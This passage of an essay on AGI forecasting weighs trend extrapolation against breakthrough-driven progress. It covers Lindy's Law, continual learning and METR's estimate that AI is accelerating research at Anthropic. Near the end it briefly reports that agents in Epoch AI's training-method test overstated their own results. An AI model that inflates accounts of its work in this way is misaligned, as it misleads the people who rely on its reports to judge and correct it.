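Any long trend in AI reflects past discoveries as well as routine work. Someone who extends the trend can argue that discoveries will continue at about the same rate, so nobody has to predict them individually. On this argument, the one-breakthrough thesis and the many-gaps view lead to the same date, because the trend has always included as many breakthroughs as were needed.

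A forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021), rejects this. It describes progress as a series of S-curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels off. The overall trend continues only if another method takes over: "if the next sigmoid doesn't show up, progress doesn't happen." Its example is Go. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, had improved for years and then stagnated. AlphaGo beat human champions by adding neural networks. In hindsight, one can draw a trend line through the old programs and AlphaGo, but programs that used only tree search still could not approach the champions in 2021.

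The Epoch Capabilities Index can help test this disagreement because it covers the arrival of reasoning models, the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott use as their measure of size. Reasoning models started about 4 points above the earlier trend line, and their scores rose more than twice as fast. Extending the earlier line would have predicted Claude Fable 5's score in 2029, three years after it was actually reached, so that trend did not include the next breakthrough. A single line from GPT-4 to Fable 5, which rises by about 11 points a year, does include it. Whether a trend includes breakthroughs therefore depends partly on where the forecaster starts it.

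Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, makes the best-known recent case for extrapolating anyway. It responds to the argument that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore far away. Alexander doesn't dispute the first two claims, but argues that they don't imply AGI is far away.

His tool is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which the expected wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. If a years have passed since the last advance of some size, the chance of another within t years is

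t / (a + t)

The transformer and the language models built on it date from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally large advance is then 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. Even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer should therefore give a 25% chance that this advance will come within three years. That is roughly when people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will arrive.

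Alexander considers these waits an upper bound, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI is starting to help them. He also doesn't expect a long delay between the invention and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have.

The same rule gives much shorter waits for a standard breakthrough. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, so at the end of 2026 there is about an even chance of another advance of that size by early 2029. That is very close to Khoja's date, but the advance need not be in continual learning. One could equally count from when researchers began working on catastrophic forgetting. If that was 30 years ago, the rule gives even odds of a solution within another 30 years and a 25% chance within ten. Lindy's Law doesn't determine which starting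 point is right, and the resulting waits differ by a factor of more than ten.

Alexander also argues that companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped, at the same rate. He concludes that extrapolating from current scaling is the best way to forecast, even for someone who thinks language models will fall short.

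### Readers' replies, and when extrapolation fails

One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that competence at tasks and the ability to learn are separate axes. Current models, the reader wrote, are already better than the average person at many office tasks, but their ability to learn on the fly "is zero". If so, progress in task competence would give no information about progress in learning.

Another reader asked whether a poor learner might be good enough, such as an AI that needed a hundred times as much repetition as a person. The reply was that where a worker needs five to ten demonstrations, such an AI would need 500 to 1,000, and it might have to hear the same correction 200 times. On this view, a slow learner is almost useless as an employee, and the ability to learn becomes valuable only near the end of its development, so a trend in usefulness would stay flat for years and then jump.

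Readers also disagreed about why models don't learn after release. Some cited Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate cannot become a real continual learner. One thought the reason was mostly economic, because a company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from letting the old one learn, and customers would have to teach each new model the job again. If that is right, Alexander's account of incentives fits this case well, and companies could make quick progress once they had a reason to try.

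A weakness of his account is that a missing ability may not cause the slowdown that he expects to send companies looking for something new. If the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't measure an ability, lacking it won't slow the index's rise. The index could rise by 14 points a year until 2030 while models remained as forgetful between sessions as they were in 2025. Companies would then have to notice the problem in some other way, most likely from what customers were willing to pay, which is the measure Patel prefers. In December 2025 he pointed out that office workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He argued that firms would spend trillions on models that could do those workers' jobs.

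Extrapolation also fails when an ability scores zero, because a straight line through two zeros stays at zero and percentage growth from zero is undefined. But scores at or near zero can rise quickly, and a forecast based only on earlier scores would miss this. GPT-4 scored zero for hearing in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 two and a half years later. The leading models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9% in September.

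Storage may behave like that, especially since its score of zero follows so directly from the scorecard's rules, or it may stay at zero for another decade. The best evidence will be a trend in learning itself, such as the number of objectives that agents gain from practice at Earthborne Rangers. That number rose from zero in July 2026 to as many as five in October, but these are again only two points, three months apart.

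A trend can also end because its inputs run out. In June 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that developers had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would mean a thousandfold increase, and he argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy spent on training make such growth impossible to sustain past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms. He therefore expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after this decade, a view he sums up as "this decade or bust". If he is right, extending a trend from the 2020s into the 2030s would overestimate progress.

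### Whether AI will find the missing advance itself

All these dates depend on research continuing at roughly its past speed. If AI speeds up AI research, a breakthrough that would have taken people ten years might take two.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

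The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

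Epoch AI's public scores give a rough check. From o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025, the best score rose by 12.8 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5, it rose by 18.2 points a year, which is also about 1.4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the endpoints, because GPT-5 Pro was about 2 points below the trend line, which makes the later rise look steeper.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from going further in the next year. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

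Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling in the rate of progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve both because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If better algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth in computing power didn't speed up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If they supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

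Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal importance,

speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, discovery that is two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. If better models speed up the work on the next ones, the effect compounds, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment in much the same way, but lists the possibilities that the estimates are wrong or that bottlenecks will appear.

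Those calculations rest on tasks with clear answers, and continual learning may not be one. Patel criticizes the idea that automated researchers will produce it. He compares it to the joke about a business that says "We're losing money on every sale, but we'll make it up in volume." In his view, the plan expects a million copies of a model that can't learn as a child does to discover how learning works, a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century.

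Models that don't learn after release could still help invent ones that do, because a researcher doesn't need to have an ability in order to invent a machine that has it. Such models can already make discoveries. Pixel Magazine reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Continual learning is also easier to check than many research goals. A computer can train a small model on one task after another, test it on all of them, and score each proposed method without a person's help, so automated researchers could try thousands. But a method that works on 20 facts or three skills may fail after six months of real work, and finding that out takes long, expensive experiments that extra research labour does little to speed up. Someone also has to judge which of many mediocre results is worth scaling up. Models have done badly at this kind of judgement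 in METR's evaluation-design task and in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, where agents overstated their own results.

METR's finding is therefore evidence of faster progress on the gaps that benchmarks measure well, but at most weak evidence of faster progress on the gap that Khoja and Hiscott consider the hardest.

### What each forecaster expects to take longest

Published dates differ by nearly twenty years, partly because they refer to different things. The table gives each person's most recent dated forecast among those discussed here.

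| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Slowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | September 2025 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027 | None named |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025, since reaffirmed | AGI Score above 95%: 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | Long-term memory storage |
| An author of *AI 2027* | June 2025 | Flexible learning after release: 50% by the end of 2028 | Automating programming |
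| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Broad human-level cognition in 2028 or 2029 | Continual learning, memory and reasoning |
| Ryan Greenblatt | June 2025 | Extreme effects from AI around 2032 | Judging its own work and learning from few examples |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning between 2030 and 2035, AGI between 2035 and 2045 | Learning on the job |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI around 2035 | Several, including continual learning |
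| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A machine that learns as well as a person between 2030 and 2045 | Generalisation |

The later dates mostly come from people who think something about learning is missing. Hassabis is the exception, with a long list of gaps and an early date. Chollet is not in the table because his latest forecast has no published year. Pixel Magazine reports that he brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The surprising results were in efficient learning in unfamiliar situations, which he had considered the slowest gap to close.

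The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Patel's AGI could fully automate 95% of office jobs, which is much harder than passing Khoja's ten tests. But their dates for memory alone also differ, since Khoja's forecast requires at least half marks for storage and Patel thinks human-level learning could take until 2035. Both could be right, because a model might remember a phone number and a story for a week, which would earn it several storage points, long before it could learn a job as well as Patel's editors did.

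Patel's disagreement with the *AI 2027* author, whose scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, is narrower. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032. He reasoned that OpenAI's first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier, so another seven years seemed long enough for somebody to find a way. He also gave even odds that AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028. The *AI 2027* author replied that they roughly agreed on the taxes and that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. The author expected research to speed up so much once AI could program better than any person that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive by the end of the year in which AI reached that level. In the scenario, continual learning arrives in stages, as companies retrain their models on data from real work every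 week, then every day, until they find a more elegant method.

METR's assessment is relevant to that disagreement, though it covered only one company. Suppose Patel was right in June 2025 that learning on the job was seven years away at the normal pace of research, and that research has gone twice as fast since October 2025. The remaining work would take about three years and four months, moving the date from mid-2032 to early 2029, close to the *AI 2027* author's date. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the date would be mid-2030. Both dates assume that research on learning has sped up as much as improvement in scores on well-specified tasks, and nobody has published a measurement of that.
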